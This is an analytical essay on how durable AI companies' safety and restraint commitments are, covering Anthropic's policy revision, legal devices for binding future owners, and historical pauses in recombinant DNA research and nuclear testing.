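Anthropic still promises to delay only in the two cases where delay would hurt it least. If no competitor is close, it can wait without losing its place, and the promise ends once it no longer believes it has a significant lead. If every serious competitor has strong safeguards, Anthropic has to match them. It makes no promise to delay in a close race where at least one serious competitor lacks strong safeguards. That may be the most likely case, since Amodei thinks the leading American labs are closely matched.

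Even these promises apply only to "highly capable" models. In February that meant a model that could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 rate, into one year. Anthropic revised this threshold in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* in April and again in July, when it explained that a model would not cross it by merely keeping overall progress steady while other sources of progress slowed down. The company admits that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

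### Anthropic's reasons and its critics

Anthropic (2026) gives several reasons for the change. Its tests were much less decisive than it expected. Its models now pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it can't show that the risk is low, but passing those tests doesn't prove that the risk is high. A long laboratory trial left the question open, and by the time such trials finish, stronger models are available. Governments have also moved more slowly than Anthropic hoped, and a single company may be unable to provide some protections alone. RAND, a research institute, judged that security able to stop the most capable state hackers is "currently not possible" and would probably require help from national security agencies.

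Anthropic's main argument is that if a careful developer pauses and others don't, the careless ones set the pace, and the careful one can no longer do safety research on the strongest models. It adds that "this situation has not yet arisen" but looks likely enough to prepare for.

Anthropic did learn that the tests were ambiguous, but its other reasons for rewriting the promise are harder to count as things it learned. By its own account, it recognised in 2023 that it might be unable to meet the later standards alone, and hoped that governments would have stepped in by then. The original promise already said that Anthropic would pause if they hadn't. Anthropic had also considered rivals with dangerous models, and had refused to treat them as an excuse. The people who wrote the first version could have said that the promise was meant for a situation like early 2026.

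Holden Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic, defended the rewrite in a personal capacity in *responsible scaling policy v3*. He points out that the company could always revise the policy, which had always included a warning that Anthropic might drop key commitments if other developers didn't make similar ones. He accepts that people could easily have got the impression that Anthropic was "binding ourselves to the mast", or making commitments it couldn't back out of. But the 2023 emergency clause was much narrower than his description suggests. It applied to an imminent global catastrophe, whereas the problem in 2026 was ordinary competition.

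Zvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, describes the new version of the policy as "basically giving up on hard commitments". He says Anthropic will instead make arguments that seem reasonable to itself and decide whether the benefits exceed the risks. He still prefers an open breach to a silent one, especially one just before a release. GovAI, an AI governance research centre, similarly argues in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* that being honest about constraints is better than keeping commitments on paper that nobody will follow. But it worries that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments without adequate replacements.

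Anthropic stopped presenting itself as what McClennen calls a resolute agent, one that sticks to its plan even when it would later prefer not to. It became what he calls a sophisticated agent, promising only what it expects to want to do anyway. This makes its remaining promises more believable, but they cover less.

### What replaced the promise

Anthropic now publishes a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of goals with target dates. It calls them public goals rather than hard commitments, and grades its own progress. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) records that on 6 October the company completed an automated method for finding ways around its safeguards against biological weapons, almost three months before the target date. It had compared the method with the work of outsiders whom it paid for finding such flaws between April and September. In February it had expressed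 only "moderate confidence" that it could manage this, so the goal wasn't trivial. But the goal was to build something, and a company that wants to stay at the frontier can meet such goals without ever giving up a model.

Anthropic also publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, in which it must explain why it thinks the benefits of its models justify the risks. The chief executive and a designated safety officer normally decide whether the assessment is adequate. If they rely heavily on the argument that rivals would create similar risks anyway, the board and the Trust must also approve the report. In 2023 the Trust had only the right to see test results and be consulted on policy changes, so its role has grown in the situation where Anthropic no longer promises to pause. In April 2026 the Trust also gained the power to request outside reviews and approve the reviewers. Policy changes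 still need only the board's approval, after consultation with the Trust.

Anthropic still paused some of its work later in 2026, after the rewrite. But each pause was voluntary, and nobody could have held the company to its old promise if it had chosen not to pause.

### Google's weapons and the police's cameras

Google's case resembles Anthropic's. In 2018 thousands of Google employees protested against Project Maven, a US military programme that used AI to analyse drone footage. That June the company's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, published *AI at Google: our principles*, which listed applications that Google would not pursue, including weapons and other technologies whose main purpose was "to cause or directly facilitate injury to people". He gave no end date, but said Google was willing to adapt its approach over time.

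Google deleted the list in February 2025, six years and eight months after publishing it. Pichai was in charge on both dates. In an accompanying post, Hassabis and his colleague James Manyika wrote of a "global competition taking place for AI leadership" and argued that democracies should lead it. In the revised principles, Google promises human oversight and respect for international law and human rights, but no longer rules out weapons. Google and Anthropic therefore justified changing their minds in much the same way, by pointing to what others were building.

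Limits on facial recognition have lasted better. In June 2020, during the protests over the police killing of George Floyd, IBM, Amazon and Microsoft announced different limits within four days of each other.

| Company | Form | What it promised | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | Open-ended refusal | To stop offering "general purpose" facial recognition, and to oppose its use for mass surveillance | It never withdrew the promise. In 2023 journalists reported that it had won a British government contract for a biometric system that includes face matching. IBM denied any conflict, because the system was not for mass surveillance |
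| Amazon | Dated pause | A one-year moratorium on police use of its face-matching software | In May 2021 it extended the moratorium "until further notice". In January 2024, after the FBI disclosed a project using the same product, it denied having relaxed the moratorium |
| Microsoft | Conditional refusal | Not to sell the technology to US police until there was "a national law in place, grounded in human rights" | Congress had passed no such law by the end of 2025. In 2024 Microsoft added a ban on US police using its hosted OpenAI models for facial recognition |

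An open-ended refusal may not outlast a one-year pause. Google's refusal ended in its seventh year, while Amazon's pause was still in force in its fourth. If Amazon keeps the pause until February 2027, it will have lasted longer than Google's refusal. The wording of IBM's refusal still stands, but it covers only general-purpose software, which leaves room for a system built specially for a government.

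Whether a promise lasts probably depends more on how tempting it is to abandon than on its form. Selling facial recognition to American police was a small business for all three companies, and giving it up won them some goodwill. Military contracts were worth far more to Google by 2025 than in 2018, and Anthropic could have lost its place among the leading labs by pausing at the frontier. None of these companies had promised to give up the product its future depended on, as a frontier lab would have to do if it refused to build AGI.

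### How often companies keep their word

Famous cases are a biased sample, because a promise becomes news when a company breaks it. Researchers have begun to check AI companies' promises more systematically.

In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), Wang, Huang and colleagues scored 16 companies on eight commitments they had made to the US government from 2023 onwards. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and the average was 53%. On the commitment to protect model weights from theft, the average was 17%, and 11 of the 16 companies scored zero. The researchers used only what companies had made public, so a lab with excellent security would score badly if it disclosed little about it. The results therefore can't establish how many companies broke their word, but they do show that outsiders often can't tell whether a company has kept it.

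At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies, including Anthropic, promised to publish safety frameworks with thresholds for intolerable risk. In the extreme, they committed "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they could not keep the risk below those thresholds. *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) assessed the twelve frameworks that companies later published, using 65 criteria taken from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The scores ranged from 8% to 35%. Nearly all the companies failed to specify the capabilities at which they would pause development.

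These scores measure the quality of documents, not conduct, and aviation had decades to develop its standards. But if a company hasn't said when it would stop, no one can catch it failing to stop. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy also seems hard to reconcile with the Seoul promise, which made no exception for cases where rivals are careless.

The promises about AI are too recent for anyone to know how most of them will end, but companies' older promises to cut greenhouse gas emissions by 2020 can already be checked. In *Limited accountability and awareness of corporate emissions target outcomes*, published in *Nature Climate Change* in 2025, Jiang, Kim and Lu traced 1,041 companies that had set such targets. Of these, 633 met their targets, 88 missed them, and 320, nearly a third, stopped reporting on them.

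So most companies kept their promises, at least by their own figures. But managers had chosen the targets and presumably thought they could meet them, and few of the targets would have required a company to abandon its main product. Jiang, Kim and Lu also found that press coverage became more favourable and environmental ratings improved when companies announced their targets, but they found no significant reaction from investors, the press or rating agencies when companies missed them. The loss of reputation from breaking a promise was close to zero for these companies, compared with 30 for the lab in the invented example.

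### The arithmetic of lasting thirty years

Suppose a company has the same chance, h, of repealing its promise each year. The chance that the promise lasts n years is then (1 − h)ⁿ. If h is 10%, the chance that it lasts 30 years is 0.9³⁰, or about 4%.

| Yearly chance of repeal | Chance of lasting 10 years | Chance of lasting 30 years | Time until repeal becomes more likely than not |
|---|---|---|---|
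| 1% | 90% | 74% | 69 years |
| 2.3% | 79% | 50% | 30 years |
| 5% | 60% | 21% | 14 years |
| 10% | 35% | 4% | 7 years |
| 20% | 11% | 0.1% | 3 years |

A promise has an even chance of lasting 30 years if the risk of repeal is about 2.3% a year. For a 90% chance, the risk would have to be about 0.35% a year, or roughly one repeal a year among 285 promises.

The five promises in this section give a very rough idea of how often such promises are repealed or broken. If all three facial-recognition limits were still in force at the end of November 2026, the five had lasted a combined total of about 28.5 years, and two had been repealed. That is a rate of about 7% a year, which gives a promise a 12% chance of lasting 30 years. Counting IBM's British contract as a breach raises the rate to about 11% and lowers the chance to 3%.

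But two repeals are too few for a reliable estimate. A standard 95% confidence interval for the repeal rate runs from just under 1% to about 22% a year, so a promise's chance of lasting 30 years could be anywhere from 77% to almost zero. Even that interval is valid only if the five promises are a random sample, which they aren't.

The table also assumes that every lab runs the same risk. If half of all labs had a yearly risk of 1% and the other half 20%, the average would be 10.5%. A single lab with that average risk would have less than a 4% chance of keeping its promise for 30 years. Yet about 37% of the labs would keep theirs that long, nearly all of them from the low-risk group. Some promises can therefore be quite durable even if the average survival rate is low, though outsiders may need ten years or more to find out which ones.

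### Years in which the risk jumps

The risk that any one lab will rewrite its promise also changes over time. It rises with the temptation to build AGI, which should grow as AGI gets closer, because the remaining work will cost less and the reward will be more certain. A lab could keep a promise made in 2026 for ten quiet years, but that would be weak evidence that it would still keep it when a rival announced it had nearly built AGI.

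The need for capital can have the same effect. Martin, in *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, describes Anthropic and OpenAI as being in a kind of prisoner's dilemma, in which neither wants to slow down without some assurance that the other won't take advantage. He thinks the likely market reaction gives both a strong incentive not to slow down, even if they sincerely want to. AI stocks fell in the week after Amodei's call for pacing in September 2026. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports that Anthropic was worth $2 trillion on its first day of trading that November and about $1.3 trillion by the end of the month. If renouncing AGI then halved the company's value, shareholders would lose about $650 billion.

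Investors don't always punish caution. Anthropic's shares rose, for whatever reason, on the day it announced its training delay, and Martin notes that Altman put off OpenAI's stock market listing over safety concerns. But refusing to build AGI means giving up the expected profits from it, which a six-week delay leaves almost intact.

Changes of leadership should also make a promise more likely to be rewritten, though the cases here don't support this. Google and Anthropic changed course under the leaders who had made the promises, and Amazon kept its moratorium after Jeff Bezos stepped down as chief executive in 2021. But a 30-year promise would have to survive several successors. If four successors each had a 25% chance of repealing it, the promise would have a 32% chance of surviving them all, even with no other risks.

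Suppose a company's promise has a 1% risk of being repealed in each of 27 ordinary years and a 40% risk in each of three crisis years, when a rival is about to win or the money is running out. Its chance of lasting all 30 years is 0.99²⁷ × 0.6³, or about 16%. Halving the risk in ordinary years raises that chance to only 19%, while halving the risk in crisis years raises it to 39%. A founder who wants the promise to last should therefore put most of their effort into making it hard to repeal quickly. Under Anthropic's policy, the board can approve a change as quickly in a crisis as in any other year.

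## Which legal forms could bind a lab's future owners and managers?

If a lab's board can easily repeal a promise, founders who want the promise to last have to give someone else a right that the board can't take back. This section compares several legal ways to do this by asking who can change the arrangement, who can enforce it in court, what it would take to undo it, and whether it survives a sale or bankruptcy. The answers mostly follow the law of Delaware, where both OpenAI and Anthropic are incorporated.

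### Eight devices, from weak to strong

A board policy, such as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, is the weakest legal form. The directors can change it, outsiders can't enforce it, and a new owner could drop it on the day of the purchase.

A lab could write its refusal into its charter, the document that creates the company. Changing a charter normally takes a proposal from the board and the votes of a majority of the shares. Founders can require more, say 80%, and Delaware law then protects the 80% rule from repeal by any smaller majority. If the charter denies the company the power to build AGI, any shareholder or the state's attorney general can ask a court to stop it from trying. But owners may be able to get round a carelessly worded clause by merging the company into another with a different charter. In *Elliott Associates v. Avatex* (1998), some shareholders kept their right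 to vote on such a merger only because their charter covered changes made "by merger, consolidation or otherwise".

Anthropic and OpenAI's main company are public benefit corporations. Their directors must balance shareholders' profits against a stated public purpose and the interests of people the company affects. Since 2020, an ordinary majority of shareholders has been enough to give up this status. In a listed company such as Anthropic, shareholders can sue over how directors strike the balance if they hold at least 2% of the shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less. But the directors win if their decision was informed, disinterested and not so bad that no sensible person would approve it, and members of the public can't sue. The status therefore allows directors to give up opportunities for the sake of the public purpose but rarely forces them to. Anthropic warns investors that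 its purpose could lead it to delay or abandon opportunities, according to NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?*

A special voting share gives one holder a power such as vetoing changes to the charter or choosing directors, so it is only as reliable as that holder. If a foundation owns the controlling shares, nobody can buy the company without the foundation's agreement. A perpetual purpose trust can hold the shares instead, with the same effect. Ordinary trusts benefit people, who can sue if the trustees misbehave. A purpose trust serves a goal, so its founding document has to name someone to enforce it. In 2022 the family that owned the clothing company Patagonia put all its voting shares into such a trust.

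If the owner is a charity, the state attorney general can enforce its purpose. In 2002 the charitable trust that controlled the chocolate maker Hershey tried to sell the company, and Pennsylvania's attorney general got a court order that stopped the sale. He was protecting local jobs and was running for governor at the time. An attorney general asked in 2045 to enforce a refusal to build AGI would also have political interests, and they might favour building it.

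A contract with an outside party comes last because no vote inside the company can change it. But the two parties can agree to cancel it, as Microsoft and OpenAI did with their restriction on Microsoft's pursuit of AGI. The outside party therefore needs a lasting reason to refuse. A charity set up to enforce the promise might have one, but a business partner probably wouldn't.

| Device | Who can change it | Who can enforce it | What undoing it costs | Sale or bankruptcy |
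|---|---|---|---|---|
| Board policy | The directors | Nobody outside | Some reputation | A new owner can drop it |
| Charter clause with an 80% vote | The board and 80% of the votes | Any shareholder; the attorney general | Winning the vote | Survives a sale of shares; a merger or a bankruptcy plan may remove it |
| Public benefit corporation | The board and a simple majority | Larger shareholders | Winning an easier vote | As above |
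| Special voting share | Its holder must agree, if the charter requires it | The holder | Persuading or replacing the holder | Survives a sale of other shares; a bankruptcy plan can cancel it |
| Foundation ownership | The foundation's board, in some countries with official approval | The foundation and its regulator | Changing the foundation's statute | No sale without the foundation; creditors can still take the company |
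| Purpose trust | Whoever the trust document names | The named enforcer, through a court | Depends on the document | As above |
| Charity under an attorney general | The charity, often with official or court approval | The attorney general | A public legal fight | The attorney general can oppose a sale; creditors still come before the charity as owner |
| Contract with an outsider | Both parties together | The outsider | Damages, or a court order | Survives a sale of shares; in bankruptcy it may shrink to a claim for money |

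### Anthropic's Trust and its founders

Anthropic set up the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a purpose trust, in 2023. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes five trustees who have no financial interest in the company. They choose their own successors. According to CNA's *Anthropic adds former Harvard science dean to oversight body*, the trustees include Ben Bernanke, the former chair of the US Federal Reserve.

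The Trust holds a single Class T share, which lets it elect and remove a majority of Anthropic's directors. It has no authority over daily management or strategy (Popular AI, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*). The trustees can't dismiss the chief executive, but the directors they choose could.

The Trust can lose its board majority when one of its seats is vacant. According to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), the Trust was entitled to fill four of the seven seats in early October 2026, but one of the four was vacant and the chief executive, Dario Amodei, could break ties. If the board had split three to three over whether to stop training, Amodei would normally have decided.

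The founding documents also let a supermajority of stockholders amend the arrangement without the trustees' consent, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023). The required supermajority would grow as the technology became more powerful. By October 2026 the company's charter contained no such provision, and converting the Class T share into an ordinary one required the Trust's consent. loops inferred that any such provision must be in the trust agreement, which Anthropic hadn't published.

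Anthropic's preparations for its stock market listing gave power to another group, its seven co-founders. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 26 October, describes a single Class F share held by a company the founders own. The share carries 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters, including the election of the directors whom the Trust doesn't choose. That percentage stays the same however many shares Anthropic sells. Each founder has one vote on how to use the share, so four of them can usually decide.

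The founders' power ends if too few of them remain eligible. If there are fewer than three eligible founders for 90 days in a row, a further 450-day period begins, after which Anthropic takes the share back without paying for it, according to Libnanews' *Anthropic*. The board then splits into three groups whose members serve three-year terms, The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* (2026) reports, so a hostile shareholder would need longer to replace the directors.

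The founders can also overrule the Trust if Anthropic's employees support them, according to thezvi's *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. Employees vote on such matters through Class E shares, which they receive almost entirely in proportion to the ordinary shares they have pledged to charity. That may be meant to favour people who care less about money, though they all chose to work at a frontier lab.

So if the founders decided to refuse to build AGI, public investors would find it very hard to overturn the decision. But the structure gives no similar protection against the founders changing their minds. Each of them had more than 240 million shares at the end of September, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*. Each founder's shares were worth about $26 billion at the closing price on 30 November. The founders have pledged to give away 80% of their equity, according to The Straits Times'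 *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via 'Founder LLC'*. This reduces the financial temptation to reverse a refusal, but each founder would still have about $5 billion in shares at that price.

Outside businesses also have influence that doesn't depend on votes. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Google can tie $30 billion of its funding to revenue targets. A lab that stopped improving its models would probably find those targets harder to meet.

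None of this forbids Anthropic to build AGI. Its legal purpose is "the responsible development and maintenance of advanced AI". A director could cite the word "responsible" to delay a model, perhaps for years, and the company could arguably fulfil its purpose with advanced but narrow systems. But Anthropic's *Public Benefit Report* (2026) measures success by goals such as solving the technical problems of AI safety and sharing AI's benefits with everyone, and doesn't treat abstaining as a way to succeed. According to the Standard, directors would have to follow the provisions about this purpose even if someone hostile to the mission obtained the Class T share, so the instruction to develop AI is one of the most durable parts of Anthropic's structure.

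### OpenAI's foundation and two attorneys general

OpenAI began as a charity in 2015, and a charity still controls it. In November 2023 the charity's board used its legal right to dismiss Altman. More than 700 of the company's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, and within five days of the dismissal the company had agreed to take him back. Any institution that tries to enforce a refusal to build AGI could face the same threat, because researchers who want to build it can leave together.

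When OpenAI reorganised in October 2025, its charity, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26% of a new public benefit corporation, OpenAI Group. Microsoft held about 27%, and employees and other investors held the rest. The Foundation appoints the Group's directors and can remove them at any time, so its control doesn't depend on the size of its stake.

The attorneys general of Delaware and California reviewed the plan because they oversee charitable assets. Both let it go ahead after OpenAI accepted conditions. Under the Delaware terms:

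- The Group's directors may consider only the mission, and not shareholders' profits, when they decide questions of safety and security.
- The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee can halt a model's release even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it.
- The committee's chair can't sit on the Group's board, and the Foundation had a year to ensure that at least one other director didn't either.
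- OpenAI must give the attorney general advance notice of significant changes in its governance.

California reached a separate agreement with OpenAI that also covers safety and the use of charitable assets. OpenAI promised to stay in the state.

These terms give public officials a role that they don't have at Anthropic, and the rule about safety is stricter than the usual duty to balance interests. But nearly the same people sat on both boards when the deal closed, so the Foundation's directors would mostly have been overseeing their own decisions. The Foundation also has a large financial stake in the Group's growth, because it received the right to additional shares if the Group's share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years. The deal valued the company at about $500 billion, so a tenfold rise implies a value of more than $5 trillion, which a lab that gave up AGI would be very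 unlikely to reach.

OpenAI's mission is to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity. Under its 2018 charter, OpenAI would also count the mission as fulfilled if its work "aids others to achieve this outcome". The directors could therefore stop building AGI without abandoning the mission, which makes OpenAI's purpose slightly easier to reconcile with refusal than Anthropic's. But the mission still assumes that somebody will build AGI. An attorney general could object if OpenAI put profit ahead of safety, but not merely because it had built AGI.

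### What long-lived owners protect

Neither company's structure is old enough to show how it will hold up, but foundations in Denmark and Germany have controlled large companies for much longer. In *Industrial Foundations as Long-Term Owners* (2018), the economist Steen Thomsen and his colleagues compared Danish foundation-owned companies with others. The foundations kept their stakes longer than other owners did, and their companies borrowed less, replaced managers less often and survived longer. According to a widely repeated figure from this research, a foundation-owned company has about a 60% chance of lasting 40 years, compared with 10% for other companies.

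Selection probably explains part of the gap, because founders tend to give foundations companies that are already doing well. Lasting a century also doesn't show that a company has held back from anything.

One example is the foundation that the physicist Ernst Abbe created in 1889, which still owns all of Carl Zeiss, the German optics company, and may not sell it. Zeiss introduced an eight-hour working day in 1900, well ahead of most employers. But it also supplied gun sights and rangefinders to the German military in both world wars, and used forced labour in the second. Abbe had protected the company's ownership and its workers' conditions, but his statute did nothing to keep it out of weapons.

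Carlsberg's foundation, created in 1876, had a rule that it must own at least 51% of the brewery's shares. In 2007, when the rule was limiting the company's growth, the foundation loosened it to require only a quarter of the share capital and a majority of the votes. The following year Carlsberg issued new shares to help pay for its part of the takeover of Scottish & Newcastle, a British brewer.

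A controlling foundation can also push a company to compete harder. By 2025 Novo Nordisk, which makes the weight-loss drug Wegovy, was losing ground to its rival Eli Lilly. That October its controlling foundation demanded a faster overhaul of the board, and the chair and six other directors announced that they would leave. If a foundation that controlled a lab was losing money to rivals, it could use the same power to end the lab's refusal to build AGI, unless its statute forbade this.

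### Giving up the means

A lab can also make AGI harder to build by getting rid of things it would need. This works without anyone enforcing a rule, but only for as long as it would take to replace what the lab gave up. The estimates of that time below are rough and assume the lab has money and wants to restart.

| What the lab gives up | Time to rebuild | What could shorten it |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights | 3 to 6 months, if it still has its chips, data and staff | A hidden copy, or a similar model that someone else has released |
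| Chip and data centre contracts | 4 months to 3 years | Spare capacity that the lab can rent |
| Research teams | 1 to 2 years | Rehiring the same people |
| Patents | Months to work around most of them; up to 20 years for one it can't avoid | Few important methods depend on a patent |

Deleting weights is probably the weakest of these steps, because the lab can train the model again, and with less compute as algorithms improve. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) estimates that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance halves about every eight months. At that rate, the lab would need about 180 times less compute after five years. The paper's range for the halving time is 5 to 14 months, so the factor could be anywhere from about 20 to 4,000. Outsiders also can't confirm that a lab has deleted every copy.

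Chips are harder to replace when demand is high. Musk's company xAI says it set up a data centre with 100,000 chips in Memphis in 122 days in 2024, but a lab that had to find a site, a power supply and a place in the queue for chips could wait several years.

Anthropic would have difficulty ending its contracts. According to thezvi, it owes about $450 billion for cloud computing over the next seven to ten years and can't cancel most of these agreements. That averages $45 billion to $64 billion a year. The roughly $132 billion it held in cash and short-term investments at the end of June 2026 would cover two to three years of payments. It could keep running its existing models on the chips it has contracted for, or rent them out. But these commitments, which outsiders can enforce in court, still give it a strong reason to keep its revenue growing.

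A lab that dissolves a research team loses knowledge that nobody has written down, such as which failed experiments not to repeat. But many of the researchers will join rivals and take that knowledge with them. A new team can also catch up quickly. Musk announced xAI in July 2023, and by February 2025 it had released a model that competed with the best.

A patent lets its owner stop others from using an invention, normally for 20 years from the application. If a lab gives its patents to a trust that refuses to license them for AGI, the lab can't get them back. But AI labs rely more on secrecy than on patents, and engineers can often find another method that works about as well. Patenting an invention would also require the lab to publish it, which would help everyone else.

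A lab that gives up several of these at once can rebuild most of them in parallel, so the total delay is shorter than the sum of the separate delays. For example, it can hire people while it waits for chips and then start training. Even a lab that had given up everything might rebuild in two to four years. That could outlast a temptation such as a rival's sudden success, but it is far short of 30 years, so giving up the means works best alongside a legal rule.

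### A clause for the coding company

The founders of the imaginary company that sells coding agents could combine several of these devices in its charter and in a contract with a separate purpose trust. Their clause might have these terms:

1. The company won't start a pretraining run above a stated number of operations. It won't train, buy or rent a model that scores above a stated level on general tests chosen by an outside auditor. It won't let agents do research on their successors unless a person approves each step.
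2. Loosening these limits takes three quarters of shareholders' votes and the consent of four of the trust's five trustees. The same rule covers a merger, a move to another state, and any sale or licence of the company's models. The trustees can tighten the limits by themselves.
3. A vote to loosen the limits takes effect after five years, and only if both bodies confirm it during the last six months.
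4. The trust and a named charity can each sue to enforce the clause. Both can inspect training records, and the founders pay for future lawsuits in advance.
5. The trust owns the model weights and patents and licenses them to the company. If a court finds a serious breach, the licence ends.

The founders put ownership in the trust from the start because courts are reluctant to enforce penalties that look out of proportion to the harm, and ending a licence is a more ordinary remedy than confiscating a company's property. But lenders would probably charge the company more, because they would have less to seize if it didn't repay them. And if researchers found a way to make AGI safe, the company would have to wait at least five years to use it.

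A chief executive who takes over in 2040 can't repeal the clause alone, but can look for ways round it. For instance, improving a rented model might not count as training one, which is why the first term covers renting. The chief executive might also persuade both bodies to vote every year to loosen the limits, so that a change is always pending. The confirmation vote makes this less useful, because both bodies have to agree again before a change takes effect.

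*Investors.* Suppose that in a crisis each of the two bodies has a 40% chance of agreeing to loosen the limits. If they decide independently, the chance that both agree is 16%. If both are responding to the same fear of bankruptcy or of a rival, it could be close to 40%. So the trustees shouldn't own shares or depend on the company for their salaries. The five-year delay also helps, because investors gain little from a vote that won't benefit them until it ends.

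If someone takes over the company by buying its shares, the clause still binds the company. The buyer can't escape the clause through a merger without the trustees' consent, and can't buy the models if the trust won't sell them. But the buyer can hire the staff, which would leave the clause binding a company with hardly anyone in it. The founders couldn't prevent this, because California largely bans agreements that stop employees from joining a competitor. In 2024, for example, Microsoft hired Suleyman and most of his colleagues at the start-up Inflection, and paid Inflection about $650 million, mainly to license its models.

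*Insolvency.* In an American bankruptcy, the company can abandon many of its contracts, leaving the other side with a claim for money. A reorganisation plan can also rewrite the company's charter. The trust's ownership of the weights and patents should hold up better, because the company's creditors can't normally take property the company doesn't own. But a court can reverse a transfer if the company was already insolvent and received too little in return. Courts can usually look back two to four years. The transfer is therefore safer if the founders make it early, while the company is healthy. Even then, creditors could sell the chips to a buyer who could use them for anything.

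A lab's charter does not bind the government. The US government can use any patented invention without the owner's permission, as long as it pays compensation. It can also use the Defense Production Act to make a company fill government orders before other customers' orders, although lawyers disagree about whether the Act could force a company to develop something new.

The defence department's dispute with Anthropic in 2026 offers some evidence that courts can protect a lab. AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview* (2026) lists a federal court order of 27 August, which ruled that the department's designation of the company as a supply-chain risk was unlawful retaliation. If that description is right, Anthropic was protected by general limits on what officials may do, which would also protect a lab with an ordinary charter. The invented company would at least have less to hand over, since a government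 can't demand access to an AGI that nobody has built. But the government could still offer the company's engineers jobs in its own programme.

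## What does the record of other renounced technologies show?

No company has been bound for thirty years by a clause like the one for the coding company, and most of technology companies' other pledges are too recent or too easy to rewrite to show whether such a clause would last. But people have given up other technologies, in some cases for thirty or even fifty years, though some bans collapsed quickly. Whether a ban lasted seems to have depended more on how badly anyone wanted the technology than on how the ban was worded.

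### Recombinant DNA

In the early 1970s biologists learned to make recombinant DNA by cutting DNA out of one organism and joining it to DNA from another. Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, planned to put genes from a monkey virus that causes tumours in rodents into a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Colleagues asked what would happen if the bacterium escaped, and he put the experiment off.

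In July 1974 Berg and ten other scientists published a letter in *Science*, *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*. They asked colleagues around the world to join them in "voluntarily deferring" two kinds of experiment. One would give bacteria antibiotic resistance, or the ability to make toxins, that they lacked in nature. The other would join DNA from animal viruses to DNA that copies itself inside bacteria. The deferral would last until scientists understood the hazards better or had found ways to stop the new molecules from spreading. The letter also called for an international meeting early the next year.

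About 150 people, mostly biologists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California in February 1975. They agreed that most recombinant DNA research should go ahead, with precautions matched to the estimated risk of each experiment. For riskier work, scientists would use weakened bacteria that couldn't survive outside the laboratory. A few of the most dangerous experiments stayed off limits. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) turned these ideas into guidelines in June 1976, then relaxed them as experiments went on without the disasters people had feared. By the early 1980s it had exempted most experiments from the guidelines.

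As far as anyone knows, scientists kept to the pause, but they gave up little by doing so. It lasted about seven months and covered only some experiments, and everyone knew when they would meet to argue about ending it. Two of the letter's signers, Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer, had invented an important method for making recombinant DNA. Stanford applied for a patent on it in November 1974, during the pause, and the patents eventually earned about $255 million. Boyer co-founded the biotechnology company Genentech in 1976.

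In 1974, most of the companies that would have lost money by waiting did not yet exist. Berg wrote in *Meetings That Changed the World* (2008) that scientists from public institutions should agree on rules early, because it would be too late once corporate scientists dominated the research. Homeland Security Newswire's *Big AI Wants to Slow Down AI Research* draws the same contrast for AI, arguing that scientific rivals may manage to restrain themselves but commercial rivals rarely do.

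### Nuclear tests

In the autumn of 1958 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain began negotiating a ban on nuclear tests, and by early November all three had stopped testing, without a treaty or inspections. At the end of 1959 President Eisenhower announced that the United States considered itself free to resume, though it would give notice first. France, which had not joined the moratorium, tested its first bomb in February 1960.

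In 1961 the Soviet Union ended a moratorium on nuclear tests that had lasted two years and ten months. On 10 July its leader, Nikita Khrushchev, told his weapons scientists that they would start testing again that autumn. The physicist Andrei Sakharov passed him a note objecting, and Khrushchev rebuked him in front of the others. The first test came on 1 September, less than eight weeks later, and the Americans resumed underground tests two weeks after that. In 1962 countries exploded 178 nuclear devices, more than in any other year.

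President Kennedy said in March 1962 that he would never again offer a nuclear test moratorium without inspections. He argued that the United States couldn't simply keep its laboratories ready in case the other side cheated, because the best scientists won't keep preparing for an experiment that may never take place. A lab that refuses to build AGI would also struggle to keep its best scientists ready to build it, though losing them might help the refusal last.

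The second halt has lasted much longer. The Soviet Union held its last test in 1990, Britain in 1991, the United States in 1992, and France and China in 1996. The American halt began as a nine-month pause that Congress imposed in 1992. The same law banned American tests after September 1996 unless another country tested. India and Pakistan tested in 1998, which lifted the ban, but the United States didn't resume testing.

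The halt in nuclear testing has continued in the United States after its legal basis there ended, and no global treaty requiring it has ever been in force. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 can't take effect until 44 named countries ratify it. Nine haven't, among them the United States and China, and Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023.

On paper, then, the second halt isn't much stronger than the first. But the nuclear powers had less need to test. The Cold War had ended, and they had data from about 2,000 explosions to use in computer simulations. They could also detect each other's tests much better than in 1958. The treaty organisation runs more than 300 stations and laboratories that detect tremors, sounds and radioactive traces, and in 2006 its unfinished network picked up a North Korean test of less than a kiloton. North Korea has tested six times, most recently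 in 2017.

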